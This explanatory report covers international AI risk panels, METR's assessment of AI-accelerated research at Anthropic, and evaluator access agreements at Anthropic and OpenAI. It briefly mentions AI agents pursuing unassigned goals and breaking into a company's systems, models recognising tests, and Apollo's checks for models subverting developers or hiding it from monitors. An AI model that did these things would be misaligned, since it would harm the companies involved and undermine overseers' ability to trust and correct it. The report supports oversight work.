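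This process makes it hard for a government to disown the result later, because its own delegates accepted every sentence. But it is slow, and any country can hold out for weaker wording. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies have to balance governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities against the freedom from political influence that scientists need to be believed.

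| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | UK trends report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published research | Published research | Published research | The institute's own tests |
| Governments' role | Nominate authors, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members | Britain runs the institute |
| Fixed words for probability | Yes | No | No | No |
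| Full reports | Every six to eight years | Yearly | Yearly, from 2027 | First in December 2025 |
| Shorter reports | Special reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs | Posts on single models and trends |

Both AI panels copied the IPCC's reliance on published research, its international membership and its rule against telling governments what to do, but not its requirement that governments approve summaries. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". That protects the scientists and saves months, but voting for the panel's members does not commit a government to its findings. The UN panel also put off broad outside review, describing its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, whereas an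 IPCC volume is reviewed before publication.

The AI panels would lose little speed by adopting the IPCC's vocabulary. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "unlikely" means 33% or less. The 2021 volume gave 0.8 to 1.3 °C as the likely range for the warming that people had caused by the 2010s, so the IPCC saw at most a one-in-three chance that the true figure lay outside that range. When the UN panel writes that national security considerations "will likely restrict access" to the most powerful models, readers have to guess whether "likely" means 55% or 95%.

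The September brief has no such scale. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The same day, members of the panel warned against apocalyptic language about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Both statements may be justified, but without a scale it is unclear how much danger the panel sees.

Climate scientists can base their probabilities on physics and a long record of observations, while AI forecasters have only a few years of trend lines and no accepted theory of why the trends should last. Numerical probabilities for AI could therefore be falsely precise. The IPCC has a separate scale for this problem, from very low to very high confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. At the September event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about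 AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". The panel could use a confidence scale to mark that difference for each finding. For example, it might have high confidence that benchmark scores have risen and low confidence that self-improving agents will follow.

### What a year's delay costs

The IPCC can afford to be slow because its subject changes slowly. The authors of the 2021 volume accepted research up to the end of January and published in August. The planet was warming by about 0.2 °C per decade, so those six months added roughly 0.01 °C. For an ability that keeps doubling, the delay matters far more. If it doubles every d months, evidence that is m months old understates it by a factor of

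2^(m / d)

According to the UN panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a year-old measurement is too low by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The table shows the factor at both ends of the range.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
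|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 14 months | 11 | 4 |
| 20 months | 32 | 7.2 |

Suppose a yearly report is published with evidence that is two months old. Just before the next edition, that evidence is 14 months old, and at the faster rate the report understates the ability by a factor of 11. If the team publishes an update every six months, the evidence is never more than eight months old, and the largest error falls to a factor of 4. Publishing more often therefore reduces the error more than finishing each report a few weeks sooner.

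The UN panel's preliminary report mixes recent evidence with much older results, and a date next to each result would have helped. It describes work by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, less than three months before publication, including the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. On AI's ability to do AI research, however, it uses results from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR released in November 2024, 20 months before the report was published. Agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on tasks of eight hours. The panel warned that such results are "a floor, not a ceiling", but it didn't estimate how much better current systems might be.

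The factor of eight applies only to the length of tasks. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as useful or dangerous. Some findings also go out of date more slowly. For example, the finding that models can recognise a test will still be true a year later, although newer models may do it more often.

Readers can update old figures if they know the growth rate, but that rate may also change. A reader who applied the eight-month doubling time in the British institute's trends report to one of its cyber results would expect task lengths to grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year. If the doubling time had fallen to four months, the true factor would be 8.

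Governments often take longer to make rules about AI than to write reports on it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered. International agreement takes even longer. At a UN summit in Barbados in 2026, Guterres called on countries to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks, and complained that governments were too often "playing catch-up" (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

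### Acting before the evidence is clear

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm. The events at OpenAI and Hugging Face illustrate the problem. Researchers had warned for years that agents might pursue goals nobody gave them, but much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments that a sceptic could call artificial. Stronger evidence came when agents broke into a real company's systems. The damage was limited, but a government that always waits for such evidence is relying on the first serious failure being small.

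Acting early on weak evidence can also do harm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, and released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If the delay was a mistake, it did little harm, but a law would be harder to reverse. The UN panel cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data that showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. A country that restricted AI at work because of the American figure might have been responding to a problem it didn't have, and false alarms give officials a reason to ignore later warnings. Badly drawn rules could also delay useful systems, such as the AI that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

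The disagreement is partly about numbers that a government can at least try to estimate. Let C be the cost of a safeguard and L the damage it would prevent. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and q the probability that a real danger does its damage before clear evidence arrives. Acting now costs C. Waiting, and paying for the safeguard only if clear evidence of danger arrives in time, costs on average

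p × (q × L + (1 − q) × C)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage from a danger that has a 10% chance of being real. A government can pay for it now or wait for clear warning, and q is the chance that warning of a real danger would come too late. If q is 30%, waiting costs $1.57 billion on average, so acting now is cheaper. If q is 10%, waiting costs $0.59 billion on average, so waiting is cheaper. The two options cost the same when q is about 18%. Two officials who agree on how likely and how severe the danger is could still disagree about acting now because one expects more warning.

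The calculation assumes that the safeguard works perfectly, which the UN panel's findings give little reason to expect, and nobody knows p or q precisely. It also leaves out smaller first steps. A government can require companies to report incidents, or train its own testers, long before it has enough evidence to restrict a model. Both steps would bring clear evidence sooner and so lower q. Publishing faster also lowers q, but only to the extent that the panels have recent evidence to publish, and the companies still hold much of it.

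## What did outsiders find inside an AI company?

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR see some of this evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company studying how much AI is speeding up AI development. They published their answer on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup probably came from its use of AI.

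### Why monitors watch AI research itself

Much of AI research is adjusting settings, running tests and comparing results, and AI agents can do more and more of it. A better model takes over more of the work, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over still more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes an extreme version, in which a company runs thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matches a top human researcher. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest advances today. One estimate, based on interviews with researchers, is that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible. These estimates are too far apart to help much with planning, which is a reason to measure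 what is happening now.

Even a twofold speedup in progress would make the expert panels' reporting schedules too slow. If an ability that doubles every four months began to double every two months, year-old evidence would understate it by a factor of 64 instead of 8.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, calls AI's effect on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It advises monitors to follow several imperfect signals at once, such as the length of tasks that agents complete alone, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. It suggests revising plans that assume AGI is far off if AI either completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

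Two further indicators are the share of experiments that agents run and "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company triples its computing power and halves the computation needed for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. If effective compute starts growing faster but chip purchases do not, the research itself must have sped up.

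Outsiders can only guess at most of these quantities. RAND's researchers expect each company to hesitate to be the only one publishing them, because competitors, regulators and journalists might use them against it. But Anthropic has published several. It rates its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If the share rose another 25 points in the next six months, it would pass half in February 2027, close to RAND's second trigger, though the remaining work may well be harder to hand over. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using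 AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Anthropic also counts code. In the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. A simple formula shows the kind of reasoning involved:

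output = C^w × E^(1−w)

If the amount of code grows eightfold and everything else a researcher does stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^w, where w is the weight of coding in the result. That factor is 2 if w is one third and 2.8 if w is one half. Kwa concluded that output more than doubles in every model he considered, provided that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. If the new code took twice as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase would really be fourfold, and with a weight of one third the gain would be only 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that the mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

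Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported a twelvefold gain in October, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It took the claim to mean that AI helps as much as if all technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and considered that very unlikely.

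Even if the polls were accurate, progress would not be 12 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. In the same formula, if the staff's work grows twelvefold and their computing power stays the same, progress is twice as fast when the staff's work has a weight of 0.28 and 3.5 times as fast when it has a weight of 0.5. A monitor has to measure the models to find out how much faster they are improving.

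### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, as usual, and used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse the data. The access had limits, though METR says it got much more than it expected (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

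METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A year would bring about 16 months of progress at the earlier rate if the figure were 1.3, and three years if it were 3. The estimate is a judgement that most METR staff on the project share, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

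The result contradicted METR's expectations. METR had reasoned that research usually brings diminishing returns and that progress depends on ever more computing power, so a clear speed-up would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR reversed its own view, which makes it less likely that its staff simply found what they were looking for.

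The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

### How to estimate a change of slope

An analyst who suspects that progress has sped up or slowed down can plot each model's score against its date and choose a breakpoint. The analyst then fits one line to the models before the breakpoint and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. In this made-up example, a company finishes a model every six months, and the breakpoint is month 0.

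| Month | Old pace continues | One jump, then the old pace | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| −6 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 0 | 142 | 142 | 142 |
| 6 | 148 | 154 | 154 |
| 12 | 154 | 160 | 166 |

Scores rise by one point a month before the breakpoint. In the last column, they rise by two points a month after it, so the ratio is 2. But a single jump and a doubled pace both give 154 at month 6, so distinguishing them requires the score of the model at month 12.

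Anthropic's released models left much the same ambiguity. Mowshowitz concedes that, from those alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. In his view, the three unreleased models that METR saw rule this out. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5 because METR included these newer models. Someone without access to Anthropic's internal scores could not have settled the question.

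With so few models, one score can change the answer considerably. If the last model in the example scored 162, a new line starting from 142 at month 0 would rise by 1.7 points a month. If it scored 170, the line would rise by 2.3. With a breakpoint at month 6 instead, the line through the first four models rises by 1.3 points a month, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5. The new pace would also look faster than it was if the analyst dated the old models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, three months before its release.

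When METR varied its own choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean almost no acceleration, whereas the confidence interval starts at 1.5. The interval reflects only the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis, so the wider range better shows how uncertain the result is.

When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so that the 1.9 exaggerates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which appeared before METR's assessment, raised nearly the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks and so score higher on its own index than in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI could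 check this by testing the three newest models itself, if Anthropic gave it access.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If that means four fifths of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at twice its old pace with AI and 1.2 times its old pace without it, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

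The most obvious rival explanation was computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had noted that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of larger models, so its jump might be temporary. But the paper's author could find no reliable figures for the computing power behind the model. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

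Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. This part of the argument works by elimination, so if METR overlooked a cause, it would credit that cause's effect to AI.

In interviews, which provide more direct evidence, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. They said that little of the speedup yet comes from AI making important contributions on its own, though METR sees signs that this will change soon. This fits METR's criticism in May that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A monitor who waited for an AI that can do a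 researcher's whole job would have missed this speedup.

METR also looked for anything that might soon slow progress, including limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months and sees a substantial risk of further acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion.

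METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have recently risen further or because the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, from uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's list of limitations in German.

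### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

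The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others.

| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are growing 1.9 times as fast | The estimate, its interval and results from other methods | Details behind finer estimates of the acceleration |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Summaries of interviews and staff polls | Most of the reasoning and the strongest evidence |
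| No major bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | The conclusion and METR's doubts about it | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

The first conclusion is therefore the easiest to check, although the scores come from Anthropic. The other two matter more for forecasting because they concern whether the acceleration will continue, but the public has to trust METR on them, as METR itself says. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same documents might have reached a figure far from 80%.

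Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

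His argument is strong for training methods that a rival could copy. It is weaker for broad findings, such as which kinds of bottleneck METR considered and how serious each one looked, since a competitor could do little with those. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. A company that cared only about its commercial lead would also redact the methods, so the redactions aren't evidence of which of his two reasons counted for more.

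### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets an early-warning threshold at two years of progress in one year, so it matters whether the speed-up is just under or just over 2. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

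In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

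METR is right about the wording. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public sentence sounded more settled than Anthropic's own analysis was. The sentence was not plainly false, since Anthropic's best guess was below the threshold. Anyone who has to say which side of a threshold a rough estimate falls on is tempted to sound too certain, and a company has an added reason to choose the side that triggers no action. Publishing the estimate with its range would have avoided the problem.

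In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further, saying that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

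Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. If the threshold applies to total progress, METR's estimate for October is equal to it. If it applies only to the part that AI causes, METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. A total acceleration of 3 would imply an AI factor of about 2.1, and a total of 1.3 would imply about 1.2. The dates also differ, because the risk report covered the July models, and two of the three unreleased models finished training later. A threshold meant to trigger new safeguards should specify the measure, the period and how sure the company has to be.

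### Other companies and the sceptics

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether AI is speeding up research as much elsewhere. OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but that describes a goal, not how fast its models are improving. METR got a lower figure when it included all developers, which gives some reason to doubt that every leading company is now moving twice as fast as before.

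A sceptic can explain Anthropic's result without giving AI much of the credit. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a normal pace afterwards would look like an acceleration, when the company was mostly catching up with its rivals. If its earlier pace had been a third faster, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4, which is what METR got with all developers included. METR itself lists the slow early growth as a reason it might be wrong. This explanation fits less well with METR's interviews and polls of Anthropic's researchers, which together suggested that AI use roughly doubles the pace of progress. But those accounts are subjective, and the evidence that might decide between the two explanations is probably among the material Anthropic removed.

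McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The scores of its next few models would be especially useful for working out why its progress has accelerated. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should fall back towards that of the other developers, but if AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should hold or rise as the models take over more of the research.

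## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish?

Anthropic invited METR in and decided how much of the evidence readers could check. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced new terms for outside evaluators. The companies pick the evaluators themselves, which some experts see as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The companies also decide which models, documents and employees an evaluator can reach, and this largely determines what the evaluator can learn about progress.

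### Degrees of access

Anyone can test the models on sale, but a company may have been using a better one internally for months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, tests of its products will understate the length of tasks its best model can complete by a factor of about 1.7. Some models never go on sale, so they don't appear in charts of public models. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions.

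Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, their tests covered how well the model could work alone for long periods, whether it deceived its overseers, and whether it could plan laboratory work, among other things. Testing before release lets outsiders learn about a model sooner and can reveal a dangerous ability before customers get it. But the tests cover only models that OpenAI intends to release, and testers learn little about how its staff use them.

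Some evaluators can also read internal documents and question staff. For a 2025 review of a pilot risk report, Anthropic gave METR existing internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence readers could not see. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation can therefore still publish criticism of it. This access lets a monitor check the company's argument, but measuring progress independently requires access to the models themselves.

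For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing, and they approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, regardless of what the companies release. Repeated tests of internal models would show the real trend in AI progress, as long as the companies share their best ones.

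An evaluator with employee-like access can search internal systems and follow up on what it finds, so it doesn't need to know in advance which documents to request. This matters most for working out why progress is speeding up. METR revised its view of Anthropic's bottlenecks several times, which would have been difficult with a single batch of documents.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the internal design of the neural network).

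Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier has similar publication rights and the deepest access, and METR is so far its only member. Neither NDTV nor UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names anyone in the middle tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, but says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage.

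Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. UA.News lists the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR is not supposed to see any of these, so if the list were complete, Anthropic would rarely have anything to redact. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a monitor needs that information to explain the pace of progress.

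As written, the October terms are still better than those of the eleven-week study, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR's first risk assessment under the October terms will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

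- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally;
- a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, along with training data, test results and records of suspicious behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's Russian report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The project had no start date at the time of that report.

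Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

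None of these assignments includes estimating how fast OpenAI's models are improving or how much AI contributes to that. The agreements could reveal a good deal about whether OpenAI controls its models, but they are unlikely to produce a figure comparable to METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic. OpenAI later published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, over time. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent sign", and outsiders can plot the data, though OpenAI chose the measure.

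An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it works badly for an employee's doubts about a test's quality, because no log can confirm them. Under this rule, OpenAI could have blocked a report from including the kind of interview evidence that METR relied on at Anthropic.

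Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

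| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, data and records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved for others |
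| Company's control over the text | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | Can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's right to comment on redactions | Can dispute them publicly | Can explain how they affect the conclusions |

In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In its announcement, OpenAI instead cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that leading American technology companies signed that month. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord but not Altman's promise, which is a fair reading of the published terms.

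### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, had already proposed five conditions for such agreements. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in generous terms, but the five conditions are still the most detailed standard available for judging the two companies.

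The letter's first condition is independence, which includes having full editorial control and not being owned or funded by the company. METR decides what its own reports conclude. SecureBio needs permission to publish, so Anthropic's lowest tier fails this condition. Apollo controls its conclusions but not how it may use what employees tell it.

Signatories also want several organisations to cover a range of risks and to be able to publish their disagreements. Anthropic's evaluators include specialists in biology, but only METR has deep access. OpenAI has brought in four organisations at once, but all four are working on alignment and safeguards.

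The letter allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Anthropic's categories seem to fit these limits, but OpenAI's right to remove "confidential information" could cover much more. The signatories also want evaluators to have unfiltered communication with the company's board, and it is unclear whether either company allows this.

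Another condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. METR is funded by donations, so a company it displeased could cut off its access but not its income. A smaller evaluator that depended on contracts would have more reason to soften its findings. It is also unclear how far either agreement protects against retaliation.

The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close, but it also bars evaluators from seeing model architecture. OpenAI falls well short because it limits evaluators to pre-approved contacts and selected records.

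METR made its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to NDTV, METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely match these. Apollo's agreement allows openness about limits and redactions, but interviews under it are private only if the employee is on the list.

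Apollo Research had itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Less than seven weeks later, it accepted OpenAI's terms as a pilot. That is defensible, because Apollo can report what the terms prevented it from finding out, and a published list of gaps would make it harder for OpenAI to offer the same terms again.

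### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security team suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to the outside researcher to disappear.

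OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it never dismisses anyone for that (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It has not said publicly what the further breach was.

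Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when METR's team spent six days in OpenAI's offices (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking intellectual property (Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). In their letter, the researchers add that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

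Outsiders cannot settle this without OpenAI's evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have found a real violation and never explained it to the people involved. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI made METR one of its four assessors six weeks later.

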